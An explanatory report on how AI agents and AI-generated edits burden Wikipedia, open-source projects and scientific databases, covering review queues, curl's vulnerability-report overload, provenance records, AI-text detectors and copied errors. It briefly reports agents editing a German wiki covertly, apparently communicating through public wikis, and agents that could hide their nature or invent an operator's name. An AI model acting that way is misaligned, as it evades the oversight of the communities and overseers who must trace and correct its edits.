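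Semnani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, looked for facts that contradict each other. One article might say that the council renamed Mill Road in 1990, and another that it did so in 1992. Their system, CLAIRE, takes a statement, searches the rest of Wikipedia for related passages and shows possible contradictions to a person. Using CLAIRE, the researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact there. Experienced editors found 64.7% more contradictions with CLAIRE than without it in the same time.

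People wrote most of the text that CLAIRE examined, so the 3.3% shows that human-written text contains mistakes too. It isn't comparable with Wiki Education's figure, because a statement can agree with every other article and still have no support in its source.

CLAIRE was also not ready to correct articles by itself. The best fully automatic system in the study had an AUROC of 75.1%, which means that it would rate a contradictory statement as more suspicious than a consistent one about three times in four, compared with half the time for guessing. A false alarm takes a few minutes of an editor's time, but an agent that acts on one may replace a correct date with a wrong one.

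Students in seven Wiki Education classes reported a similar division of work. They answered a short survey when they used AI for their assignments, and rated it helpful in 87% of the 102 responses. They used it to find sources, spot gaps in articles and check their own drafts, and none reported using it to write the text.

### Which errors do automatic tests catch?

Suppose an agent changes "Mill Road" to its new name in a route-planning program. If the edit makes the program crash when someone looks up an address there, an automatic test can catch the error before anyone reads the code. But if the council renamed a different Mill Road, in the next town, the program still runs and passes every test, and only someone who reads the council's decision would notice the mistake.

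Even for code, tests cover only what somebody thought to test. This is why the speed improvements that Qi and colleagues examined could change a program's behaviour unnoticed, and why some of the security repairs passed their tests without removing the flaw. Contributors also can't easily learn from a test that the project already has a function for the same job. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) analysed 92,042 comments that reviewers left on agents' pull requests, with data up to September 2026. In 6.5% of them, the reviewer mentioned existing code outside the proposed change. Farrag's software misses many such comments, so the real share is probably higher. These comments were more common in larger projects, and the pattern was similar for people's pull requests, so human contributors need this help from reviewers too.

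Encyclopedia text has much less protection. A script can check whether a cited web page or book exists, which would catch many of the invented sources in Wiki Education's flagged articles. But it would miss real sources that don't support the text, which were about ten times as common as invented ones. Wiki Education's staff noted that most of the edits they removed had looked acceptable until someone opened the source.

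Maps and databases are in between, because software can catch only some of their errors. It can flag a street with no name or a person who died before being born, but not a plausible wrong name. None of the studies above covers OpenStreetMap or Wikidata. The nearest example is rambot, whose defective articles reproduced errors in the census data, so comparing the articles with their source would not have revealed the errors.

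## Who pays for checking the edits?

An agent can change a street name in a route-planning program in a few minutes. A volunteer may need half an hour to read the change, find the council's decision on the name and check that the agent changed the right Mill Road. The agent's operator pays for the edit, but checking it takes up the community's volunteer time.

Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, quotes an extreme example from Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Sorting them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000 in labour, about 400 times the price of the scan, excluding any fixes. The half hour is a round figure, but even at one minute each, sorting would cost over ten times as much as the scan.

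Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain the database engine Apache DataFusion, used to feel he owed a review to anyone who had made the effort to write a change. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, he describes giving up this rule. One account had opened 12 pull requests in under three hours, and he doubts anyone had given them much attention.

Contributors can gain even from changes that nobody needs, because GitHub shows contributions on people's profiles and recruiters look at those profiles. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, suspects that many people now ask a model to choose some projects, find problems in them and open pull requests, just to improve their profiles. He attributes this suspicion to his cynical side and has no figures for how common the practice is.

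### Why a small increase can cause a long wait

Suppose the route-planning project can review 40 changes a week. If changes arrive at random, queueing theory gives the average time from submission to decision as

W = 1 / (μ − λ),

where μ is the number of changes the project can review each week and λ is the average number that arrive. At 30 arrivals a week, W is 1/(40 − 30) = 0.1 week, or about 17 hours. At 39 arrivals, it is a full week. A 30% increase in submissions has made the wait ten times as long. At 60 arrivals, the formula no longer applies because the queue never settles down. The backlog grows by 20 changes a week and passes 1,000 within a year.

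The formula assumes a single queue, changes that arrive independently of each other, review times that vary randomly (with an exponential distribution), and reviewers who never stop while work is waiting. Agents often submit changes in bursts, which makes waits longer than the formula predicts. Real backlogs don't grow forever, because contributors give up and maintainers close old pull requests. But however arrivals and review times vary, if a project receives 60 changes a week and reviews 40, then 20 a week go unreviewed.

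Better changes don't necessarily shorten the queue. Suppose half of the 30 weekly changes used to be worth merging, and now three-quarters of the 60 are. The reviewers still get through 40, but they merge 30 good changes a week instead of 15, so the program improves faster. But another 15 good changes and 5 bad ones join the backlog every week, and everyone waits longer. Higher quality would stop the backlog from growing only if it also cut the time per review by a third, from 30 minutes to 20. It may instead make reviews longer, because a reviewer can dismiss obvious nonsense quickly but has to study a plausible change.

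### Are reviewers falling behind?

DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. Over roughly the same period, the number of accounts opening their first pull request there each month more than tripled.

The most detailed measurements come from a software firm whose chief technology officer told developers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers there in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. By April 2026, the firm's developers were opening 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the firm had labelled about 90% of them as AI-written. The number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

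Reviewers coped by looking less closely. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without commenting. The firm could direct these reviewers to review more because they were its employees, but maintainers of a volunteer project can only ask for help.

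Open-source projects may have become more careful with agents' pull requests. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025, over half of the agents' merged pull requests in its sample had received no human review. By early 2026, this share had fallen close to 14%, the usual figure for people's pull requests. This is good for quality but means more work, since people now review about 86 of every 100 merged pull requests by agents, up from fewer than 50.

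The agents' operators do some of the checking. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a different trend in the open-source projects of AI developers and other large organisations, where human review declined as signs of automation increased. The review rate for AI-written pull requests was lower than for others by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. Both studies counted reviews and did not measure how much time reviewers spent.

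Maintainers could plan better if they knew which changes would take the most work to review. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this can be predicted from what a maintainer can see when a pull request opens, such as the length of its description and the number of files it changes. The models explained only 20% of the variation in the number of review comments and 12% in the time to merge.

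They did no better at predicting which pull requests projects would accept. On a common measure of accuracy, the F1 score, the best model scored 0.958, but always guessing "merged" scored 0.957, because projects had merged about 92% of the sample. The models didn't analyse what the code did, so a language model that read the code might do better.

### What happened at curl?

Programs use curl to transfer data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, says it has perhaps thirty billion installations, in devices ranging from phones to kitchen equipment. From April 2019 the project ran a "bug bounty", which paid people who reported security flaws. Stenberg says it paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

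More than 15% of reports to curl's bug bounty used to describe real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the figure fell below 5%, as people sent in flaws that language models had invented. According to LWN, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, first asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Shaming them in public helped somewhat, but not enough. The project ended the bounty on 31 January 2026.

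The number of reports fell at first, but around March the reports became accurate. By late May, they were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day, and Stenberg was spending almost all his time on them. His wife told him for the first time that she was concerned about his working hours. The invented reports had wasted time and hurt morale, but the accurate ones caused a worse overload. According to Stenberg's October slides, each report takes hours or days to assess, and better reports take longer.

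In July, curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the month. Stenberg wrote that they felt relieved within days and finally had time to review other people's pull requests. They expected a flood of reports when they reopened in August, but received only seven in the first week, according to Stenberg's weekly report of 8 August.

The relief did not last, and for several days in October about ten reports arrived each day, according to Stenberg's weekly report of 24 October. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, an expert at the Open Source Security Foundation suggested that each report takes two to eight unpaid hours. Even at two hours each, a day's ten reports would take twenty hours.

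Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, writes that the "AI slop" people often advise him to ignore has been practically gone since spring, and that ignoring real flaws would leave curl's users vulnerable. The project had received hundreds of reports in recent months, all of which involved AI to some extent. The release of 14 October fixed 22 vulnerabilities, including one serious enough that the maintainers brought the release forward by a few weeks.

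On 26 October, curl began requiring people to report less serious flaws in public, where anyone can help to assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, acknowledges that this spreads the work on each report among more people but doesn't reduce it. Sharing the work this way also puts curl's users at greater risk, because attackers have longer to exploit a flaw before the fix comes out.

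Soon afterwards, the project received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that one of curl's maintainers had asked to check the code. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five of them. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong because its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described. Thirteen days after the email, eleven of the bugs still needed fixing. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but mostly trivial, and said the project might reconsider taking part.

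He would like the companies that use curl to pay for more developers. The July break was a small test of their interest, because paying customers continued to receive support throughout, but no new company signed up.

### The cost of agents that only read

Agents and other bots cost a commons money even when they don't edit. Bots made 35% of page views on the Wikimedia Foundation's sites but 65% of the most expensive traffic, according to 2025 figures in Petrillo and Müller's *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*. The foundation can answer many of people's requests cheaply from copies of pages kept in data centres around the world. Bots also request obscure pages, which more often have to come from a main data centre, and that costs more. The foundation's bandwidth use had risen by 50% since January 2024, largely because of bots.

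The foundation raises money to run these servers, and its engineers spend much of their time dealing with disruptions. It wants heavy users to pay through a service called Wikimedia Enterprise. The figures cover every kind of bot, including those that collect text in bulk, so they don't show how much of the cost comes from agents. But an agent that reads ten related articles before correcting one puts more load on the servers than a careless agent, though it may save volunteers some work.

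### What do the remedies cost honest newcomers?

Some software projects now refuse all outside pull requests. MacManus (2026), in *PRs NOT Welcome*, reports that Flue and tldraw do this partly because most of these requests are AI-generated, and that the maintainers prefer to use their own agents. GitHub now lets any project limit pull requests to its collaborators, the people who already have permission to change its code. These restrictions hurt honest newcomers the most. Someone who has found a bug and written a good fix can't submit it, and the project loses a way to find future maintainers.

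A list of trusted contributors is less drastic if newcomers can earn a place on it. Lamb (2026) has adopted an informal version. He used to give priority to new contributors, but he says in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* that he will now focus on people who use the software. A newcomer can meet this test by explaining what problem she ran into. Students who want to learn by contributing will find it harder to meet, and Lamb thinks they can now learn more from AI tools than from overworked maintainers.

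Code from contributors on a trusted list can still be unsafe. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, points out that trusted accounts published the malicious releases in the xz backdoor and Shai-Hulud worm attacks. Reviewers who check trusted contributors less carefully save time but take on that risk.

Limits per person are much gentler, because they hardly affect a newcomer with one fix to offer. In October, curl reduced the number of pull requests a contributor may have open at once to two, whether or not they use AI. DataFusion has a limit too. In Moraes and Wolf's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* (2026), GitHub promotes such limits as a way to manage volume.

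But these limits only restrain accounts with many open pull requests. A limit of two per person cuts a queue of 60 to 12 if six people have ten open each, but has no effect if sixty people have one each. It can therefore do little about a surge of new accounts like the one at DataFusion if each opens only one or two.

Charging for each submission would discourage mass submissions more directly. Stenberg decided against it for curl because international payments and refunds would create more work and a fee would put off some people who had found real flaws.

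Maintainers can also reject whatever looks machine-made, which takes them little time. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, found that they typically closed such pull requests within three days, usually without giving a reason. Those who gave one sometimes cited only a feeling that the work looked like AI. A newcomer who wrote her own code could have it rejected in the same way and never learn why. Maintainers flagged the most pull requests as slop in May 2026, but the later decline could mean that the code improved or that maintainers stopped labeling it.

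### Can agents do the reviewing?

If agents can write sixty changes a week, perhaps other agents can check them. Vercel, a software company, is trying this on its open-source AI SDK, which had almost 800 open pull requests in late June 2026. According to MacManus, agents in such systems typically sort incoming changes, reproduce reported bugs and review the code, and then a person decides whether to merge it.

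In the queue example, suppose that 20 of the 60 weekly changes are good. An agent that rejects 28 of the 40 bad ones and 2 of the good ones leaves 30 for people to review, which brings the average wait back down to 17 hours. But it also turns away two honest contributors a week, some of them perhaps on their first attempt. The project could let them appeal to a person, but the appeals would add to the queue.

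Letting agents approve changes is riskier, because mistakes then reach users. The best test so far is a study by He et al. of one company, where the share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, overtaking human review. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly, and in the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but people still reviewed 68% of the pull requests, and neither measure would detect a flaw that nobody had noticed yet.

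Automated review also didn't remove the wait for people. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to merge after their first human review than other pull requests of similar size by the same developer.

The results from OSS Scanner suggest that an automated reviewer would need help judging which bugs matter. The scanner was right that something was wrong with the code in 41 of 45 cases, but the maintainers agreed that the problem was a vulnerability in only five, partly because they had recently raised their standard for what counts as one. Even so, the scanner was much worse at judging which bugs matter than at finding them, and a project with too many reports needs that judgment. The maintainers' project already used AI tools to review code and look for flaws, but they were still overwhelmed.

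Lamb sees a similar weakness in AI-written code. He writes that much of it is correct but solves the wrong problem or one that nobody has. A reviewing agent could confirm that the code works and still miss this, unless it knew what the project's users needed.

Somebody also has to pay for the reviewing agents. In April 2026, the company that He and colleagues studied spent an average of $856 per developer on Claude Code, one of its AI tools. Most volunteer projects can't afford that, so they would need a sponsor.

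## How can people tell which edits an agent made?

Suppose a council renames Mill Road, and two years later someone notices that the town's Wikipedia article gives the wrong new name. She will want to know who is responsible for the edit so she can ask them to explain it. If a program made the edit, she also needs to know which one, because it may have made the same mistake on other pages. And she needs the source to find out what the street is really called.

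A provenance record should cover all three, because any of them can be missing. For example, an agent might cite the council's decision correctly but use an account that nobody is responsible for, and a respected editor might add a street name from memory.

Knowing which tool made a change also affects how people check it. Li and colleagues cite experiments that tracked programmers' eye movements and their use of a code editor. Programmers who knew that a model had written some code searched and checked more. This took more mental effort, but they did better on some tasks.

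### What the records show

Wikipedia's software adds a line to an article's history whenever someone saves an edit. An invented example:

```
14:02, 3 November 2026 | StreetHelper | +3 characters
Summary: Updated street name per council
Tag: Visual edit
```

The software automatically records the time, the account and the exact change for every edit. It also adds tags that show, for example, which editing window the person used. If StreetHelper had a bot flag, lists of recent changes could mark the edit with a "b". The missing "b" doesn't prove that a person made the edit, and nothing in the line identifies a model or an operator. Any source is in a footnote in the article.

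Most software projects use Git, which stores a project's history as a series of saved changes called commits:

```
Author:    Ana Ruiz
Committer: Tom Beck
Date:      3 November 2026

Rename Mill Road to Foundry Road

Assisted-by: ExampleModel 3
Signed-off-by: Ana Ruiz
```

For each commit, Git records an author, who wrote the change, and a committer, who added it to the repository, but it accepts whatever names people type. A cryptographic signature is better evidence, because only someone with the right secret key can produce it. However, if a person lets an agent use their key, the agent's commits will carry that person's signature.

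The last two lines are trailers, notes in a fixed format at the end of the message. "Signed-off-by" is typed text, not a cryptographic signature. "Assisted-by" names the AI tool, as the Linux kernel's maintainers asked contributors to do until autumn 2026. Neither line shows how much of the change the model wrote or whether Ana read it. She also gives no source for the new name.

Wikidata attaches references to individual facts:

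```
Item:       a street in the town
Statement:  official name: Foundry Road
Start time: 1 November 2026
Reference:  stated in: council minutes, 12 October 2026
            retrieved: 3 November 2026
```

A reader can see exactly which fact the minutes should support, and a program can list every other statement that cites them. The account that added the statement appears only in the item's edit history, so people who download just the facts don't get it. The reference also doesn't prove that anyone opened the minutes. A real source that doesn't support the fact would look normal here, and Wiki Education found that this was the usual problem in the AI-written articles it examined.

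Protein databases also label how each conclusion was reached. Laboratories have tested only a small fraction of known proteins, so software predicts what the others do, often from their resemblance to proteins that scientists have studied. The Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary for describing what genes and proteins do, gives each description an evidence code:

```
Protein:     Example protein 1
Function:    ATP binding
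Evidence:    IEA
Reference:   automatic rule 12
Assigned by: Example database
Date:        3 November 2026
```

IEA stands for "inferred from electronic annotation", which means that software assigned the function and no curator checked that assignment. The code IDA means that a curator found the function in a report of a direct laboratory test. These codes stay with the data when people copy it, so a biologist can leave out all the automatic annotations. A copied Wikipedia article has no such labels on the sentences a bot wrote.

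The code doesn't show how often the automatic rule is wrong. It would also be a poor fit for entries made by an agent that reads laboratory reports and records the results. If no curator checked these entries, they would presumably get the code IEA, the same as a guess based on resemblance, even though the evidence came from an experiment.

In wikis and code, it is usually easy to find the account or key behind an edit, but people learn which tool was used only if someone chooses to disclose it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* that DseWiki's moderator took the agents' edits for spam, and that researchers discovered only in late August that agents had made them. By then the agents had already returned for a last burst of edits on 1 and 2 July, according to a timeline in Willison (2026), *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating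 via public wikis*.

### Signs of undeclared AI text

Wikipedia's volunteers keep a public guide to signs of AI writing, which lists features that often appear in chatbot text. The guide attributes many of them to the fact that language models tend to produce statistically likely text, and so replace unusual details with general praise. For example, a model might call the inventor of a train-coupling device "a revolutionary titan of industry". Other signs include opinions credited to unnamed experts and long, formal edit summaries for minor changes.

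Technical traces left by a chatbot are stronger evidence. A chatbot's links sometimes turn into placeholder code when someone pastes its answer into Wikipedia. ChatGPT may also add its own name to the web addresses it cites. Such an address almost proves that someone used ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT wrote the text, because some editors use it only to find sources.

Invented references can also be a sign that an agent made an edit. The last digit of an ISBN, the number that identifies a book, depends on the other digits, so software can detect many made-up ISBNs. A reference to an invented paper may include an identifier that belongs to a real, unrelated paper.

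The guide advises editors not to treat these signs as the problem to fix. An editor who deletes the flowery adjectives may leave a false statement in place and remove the clue that would have led others to it. The signs also change as models do. Newer models, for example, write subtler praise of their subjects than older ones did.

Another suggestion is to ask the editor about the mistake. A person who mistyped a link can usually supply the right one and explain what happened. This test is weaker for agents because they can search for the right link and write a plausible explanation. TomWikiAssist answered questions about itself at length.

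*維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes what Wikipedia volunteers do once they suspect that AI wrote a passage. They can use WikiBlame to find who added it, look through that account's other recent edits and open the cited sources. An article about a beetle, *Estola albosignata*, had an AI-written passage that cited real German and French sources, but both were off topic, and the French one was about a different creature. One volunteer has built an AI tool to help find such mismatches, but it also makes mistakes.

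### Filters and the paste warning

English Wikipedia also uses automatic edit filters to look for AI text. It added one for possible AI-generated text on 5 December 2025 and another for citations that may have come from a chatbot on 16 September 2026. A rule that looks for a chatbot's name in a link will rarely flag people who didn't use a chatbot, but anyone who knows about the rule can delete the name before saving.

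On 24 September 2026, English Wikipedia switched on a warning for people who paste text from a chatbot into its visual editor, the editing window that resembles the finished page. The other language editions followed on 8 October. Text copied from a web page often includes hidden formatting code. Text from Google's Gemini, for example, contains a distinctive label, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Identify pastes from popular LLMs*, an entry on the developers' task list. If the editor finds such a label, it prompts the person to keep or remove the text.

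The developers expected to miss some cases because AI companies keep changing this code. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Introduce an LLM-specific version of Paste Check* records volunteers' tests of an early version. One tester found that it recognised text from Gemini however she copied it. It recognised text from Claude only if she selected the text by hand instead of pressing Claude's "copy" button. Another tester's usual way of pasting on a phone didn't trigger the warning. The developers may have fixed some of these gaps before the launch. They hoped the warning would make newcomers think twice and show experienced volunteers which edits to check.

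Checking for text pasted into Wikipedia's visual editor does little about agents, because an agent can send its edits through the interface that Wikipedia provides for programs.

### How often is a flag right?

Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI edits and wrongly flags only 1% of human ones. How far an editor can trust its flags depends on how common AI edits are. For 10,000 edits:

| | 5% of edits are AI-made | 0.5% of edits are AI-made |
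|---|---|---|
| AI edits flagged | 450 of 500 | 45 of 50 |
| Human edits flagged | 95 of 9,500 | about 100 of 9,950 |
| Share of flags that are right | 83% | 31% |

In general, if *p* is the proportion of edits that are AI-made, the share of flags that are right is

0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*)).

The detector is equally good in both columns and rarely mistakes a human edit for an agent's. But the second column has so many more human edits that these mistakes outnumber the agent edits it correctly identifies.

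When it discusses people's own judgment, Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing overlooks how the share of mistaken tags depends on how many of the pages examined are AI-written. It cites a study in which heavy users of language models judged about 90% of articles correctly, and concludes that an expert who tags ten pages as AI-written has probably made one mistake. That would be right if about half the pages she examined were AI-written. If only 5% were, and she was equally accurate on both kinds, she would correctly tag 450 of every 10,000 pages and wrongly tag 950, so about seven of her ten tags would be mistakes. In practice she probably looks mostly at pages that already seem suspicious, which makes her tags more reliable.

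Checking a second edit from the same account helps less than it would if the detector's mistakes were independent, because a person whose style resembles a chatbot's may set off the detector every time. With independent mistakes, two flags in a row would be right about 98% of the time, even when only 0.5% of accounts used AI for their edits. Opening the cited source can show that the text needs correcting, though it can't prove that a model wrote it.

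English Wikipedia's rules take these errors into account. 林 notes that a high detector score is not enough for speedy deletion. The March 2026 guideline on AI text, quoted by Boing Boing, also requires evidence beyond writing style before editors impose sanctions, because some people write like language models. Falsely accusing newcomers of using AI can drive them away.

Wiki Education uses its detector more freely because someone wrongly flagged would get an unnecessary email rather than a block. Wiki Education reports that the detector produced 1,406 alerts in the second half of 2025, 314 of them about live articles.

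Even a perfect text detector would not identify every agent. It would not show whether a person read the text before saving it, and when an agent changes "Mill Road" to "Foundry Road", there is hardly any text to analyse.

### Why would an operator disclose an agent?

TomWikiAssist disclosed that it was an AI agent and stayed blocked. HermeneuticMind, the second suspected agent, never explained what it was, and administrators blocked it too. These cases don't show that hiding works, but editors only know about the agents they have caught. The Wikipedian worries most about agents that edit quietly, one article at a time, and never reveal themselves. In a long discussion of the problem, one editor bet that any participant could run an agent on Wikipedia undetected.

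Operators can have an incentive to hide their agents. Suppose an operator thinks she has a 30% chance of approval if she asks to run an agent, and a 20% chance of getting caught if she runs it without asking. By her estimate, its edits have an 80% chance of surviving if she hides it and a 30% chance if she asks. If getting caught means losing only those edits and an account she can replace in a minute, she has no selfish reason to ask.

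Asking for approval would be the operator's better choice only if the penalty for getting caught were at least 2.5 times what the edits are worth to her. If her chance of approval were 70%, a penalty of half their value would be enough. So a community can encourage disclosure by approving more good agents as well as by catching more hidden ones. But it shouldn't approve bad agents just to reward their operators' honesty. Many operators will also disclose just because the rules require it.

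A penalty also has to reach the operator. TomWikiAssist named its operator without being asked, but an agent could make up a name, as The Wikipedian points out. Editors might then blame a stranger. A trusted organisation could verify who runs each declared agent. A ban could then apply to the operator, who couldn't escape it by opening another account.

### Making agents identify themselves

Websites usually identify a visiting program by a line of text that the program sends about itself. That line can be false, because a program can send any text, just as a Git user can enter any name as the author.

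A signed request is harder to fake. The company running an agent signs each request with a secret cryptographic key and publishes a matching key, which the website uses to check the signature. The website could then block the company's agents, or let them read but not edit. An internet standard called HTTP Message Signatures specifies how to sign requests and check the signatures. If the company adds the signature on its own servers after the agent has sent the request, the agent can't leave it out.

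Signatures would have made the DseWiki agents much easier to trace to OpenAI. But someone would still have had to check them, and a neglected wiki with one moderator is among the sites least likely to install software for that.

The same system would not have identified TomWikiAssist. OpenClaw, the program behind it, normally runs on the operator's own computer or a rented server. It uses a company's model to choose each step, then sends requests to Wikipedia directly, so Anthropic, whose model TomWikiAssist used, would have had no request to sign. The operator could have signed the requests, but an operator who wants to hide an agent won't.

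The Wikimedia Foundation wants AI companies to take on more of this work. After finding edits that it attributed to OpenAI's agents, it said AI companies' systems should at least operate in a way that non-profit website owners "can easily identify", Greig reports. Shortly before the foundation published its findings, members of both parties at a US Senate hearing suggested making AI companies liable for damage their agents cause.

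A good argument for making companies identify their agents' edits is that a company that runs an agent can record what it does, while a website has to infer who sent it. According to Bot Mutiny, the foundation has published a list of the edits it found, and OpenAI could compare that list with its own records, if it kept them. A legal duty to answer questions about which edits a company's agents made would help small sites that can't afford an investigation, but it would not cover people who download a model and run it themselves.

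Companies can also watermark text by making a model choose words in a pattern that software can detect. Google tested this on about 20 million Gemini responses, and users found the marked text as good as the unmarked text. Unlike the hidden code that Wikipedia's paste warning looks for, a watermark is in the words themselves, so it survives ordinary copying. But rewording can weaken a watermark, and a new street name is too short to hold one.

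### The privacy objection to identity checks

Verifying the operators of declared agents doesn't help identify undeclared ones. To catch those, Wikipedia would have to check the identity of every editor, including the many who have never used an agent.

Many of those people don't want to give their names. Adair notes that the editor Barkeep49, like many others, prefers not to disclose his name. Someone who writes about a violent group or an authoritarian government may have good reason to fear being identified, and a promise to keep names secret does little to protect them if the list leaks or a court orders its release. Even people with nothing to fear may not bother to upload a passport just to correct a street name.

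A less intrusive check would have an outside organisation confirm that each account belongs to a different person, without telling Wikipedia who that person is. This could stop one operator from running a hundred accounts. But the organisation might keep records that someone could steal, and the check would exclude people without the required documents. It also wouldn't show who was editing on a given day, because a verified person can give an agent her password.

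## How does one wrong edit spread?

Suppose a town council renames Mill Road to "Foundry Road", but an agent misreads the minutes and changes the name to "Foundry Lane" in the town's Wikipedia article. An editor notices three weeks later and reverts the edit. By then a local newspaper has printed the wrong name, a volunteer has translated the article into French, and a property website has copied the name into the addresses of forty houses. The revert changes none of these. Each is a derived resource, which is something people built from a commons that keeps its errors after someone corrects the original. Programs and language models can be derived resources too.

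### When Wikipedia cites its own copy

The newspaper story could bring the error back through circular reporting. An editor looking for a source for "Foundry Lane" may find the story and cite it. The name then seems to have independent support, although the reporter took it from Wikipedia.

In February 2012, a lecturer warned a class against using Wikipedia as a source and mentioned that a friend of his had named himself there as the inventor of the toaster. A student called Alex changed the article to say that Alan MacMasters, the friend sitting next to him, had invented the toaster in Edinburgh in 1893. A year later, Alex created a separate article about MacMasters and illustrated it with a photo of himself that he had edited to look like a nineteenth-century portrait.

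Alex kept adding false details. When the media repeated them, he cited those reports in the article as evidence. According to the BBC's *Alan MacMasters*, more than a dozen books named MacMasters as the toaster's inventor, and a Scottish primary school held a day of activities in his memory. In 2018, the Bank of England included MacMasters in a list of 989 scientists who might appear on the £50 note.

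The hoax lasted until July 2022, when a 15-year-old named Adam thought the photo looked edited and wrote about it on Reddit. Wikipedia's editors nominated the article for deletion within a day of hearing about it. The hoax may have lasted so long because some of its references did contain the claims. An editor who opened those sources, as Wiki Education's staff did with the articles they checked, would have found nothing wrong. Comparing dates would have been more useful, because a man who invented the toaster in 1893 should have been mentioned somewhere before 2012.

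### Errors in translation

A faithful French translation of the town's article would copy "Foundry Lane" into French Wikipedia, and a careless one could also add new mistakes.

By early March 2026, English Wikipedia editors had found many such mistakes in the work of the Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a nonprofit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles using language models. Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby and had blocked TomWikiAssist, checked the first few translations on a list and found several errors, according to 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles*. A draft about the La Bourdonnaye family of France cited a book page that doesn't mention the family. An article about the French Senate election of 1879 had gained paragraphs whose sources were about something else. Other translations had swapped sources or added unsourced sentences.

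OKA's job advertisement offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and expected translators to publish 5 to 20 articles in that time. Its founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, told 404 Media that OKA pays by the hour and sets no fixed quota. He said some of the bad translations came from people who had produced an unusual amount for the hours they worked, which in retrospect was a warning sign.

The editors decided not to ban OKA's translations. Instead, a translator who receives four justified warnings within six months for text that fails verification will be blocked if it happens again. Other editors may then delete everything that translator added without checking every sentence, unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it.

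According to OKA's own figures, reported in Zimmermann's *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026), translators changed 27% of the AI-generated text before publishing it. Of their corrections, 74% fixed problems the model had introduced, and the rest fixed weaknesses in the original article. Only 5–6% of the errors altered the meaning. These figures cover only the errors OKA found, so they don't show how many it missed.

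The 26% is a benefit of translation, because translators have to read the original closely. But a translator who fixes a weakness only in the translation leaves it in the original.

After the dispute, OKA began requiring translators to have a second model compare each finished draft with the original. That comparison could catch an added paragraph, but not "Foundry Lane", because the original contains the same mistake. To find the error, someone would have to check the council's minutes, and small language editions have few people to do that.

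### Database entries inferred from other entries

Protein databases provide some of the best measurements of copied errors, because they have relied on copying for decades. Software assigns a new protein the function recorded for a protein with a similar sequence, and may later copy that function from the new protein to others. One sentence appears more than seven million times in TrEMBL, a database filled in by software, according to *On Patterns and Re-Use in Bioinformatics Databases* (2017).

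Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, checked 7,255 entries for enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions. They chose 37 families that laboratories had studied closely, so they could test whether each entry's sequence fitted its stated function. Swiss-Prot, where curators review entries by hand, had almost no errors for most families. In three databases that rely mainly on software, the average error rate ranged from 5% to 63% across the six larger groups that contain the families. For 10 of the 37 families, more than 80% of the entries in at least one database were wrong.

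In GenBank NR, the database the researchers examined most closely, 85% of the wrong entries gave a more specific function than the evidence supported. One entry called its protein mandelate racemase, although the sequence matched a different enzyme in the same group. Eleven other entries with very similar sequences had the same name, which suggests that the error had spread from one entry to the others.

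Among the proteins that Schnoes and colleagues studied, almost none of the entries submitted to GenBank NR in 1993 listed the wrong function, compared with about 40% of those from 2005. They think copying was a main cause, but they couldn't trace how the errors spread because the records rarely showed where a listed function came from. Error rates for other proteins may be lower, because they chose groups whose members are easy to confuse.

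Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007), in *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*, compared copied and uncopied entries more directly. They added errors to Gene Ontology data at known rates, measured how much this reduced accuracy, and used the result to estimate the existing error rate. They estimated that 49% of the functions curators had inferred from similar sequences were wrong, compared with 13–18% of the rest.

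These figures are old, and the nearest thing to an update covers a single class of enzymes. *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* (2021) tested 122 proteins in the laboratory and found that some did not have the function listed in their entries. It inferred from the sequences that at least 78% of the class might be listed with the wrong function. The problem had therefore persisted, but one class can't show whether the databases as a whole had improved.

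### Software that depends on a faulty package

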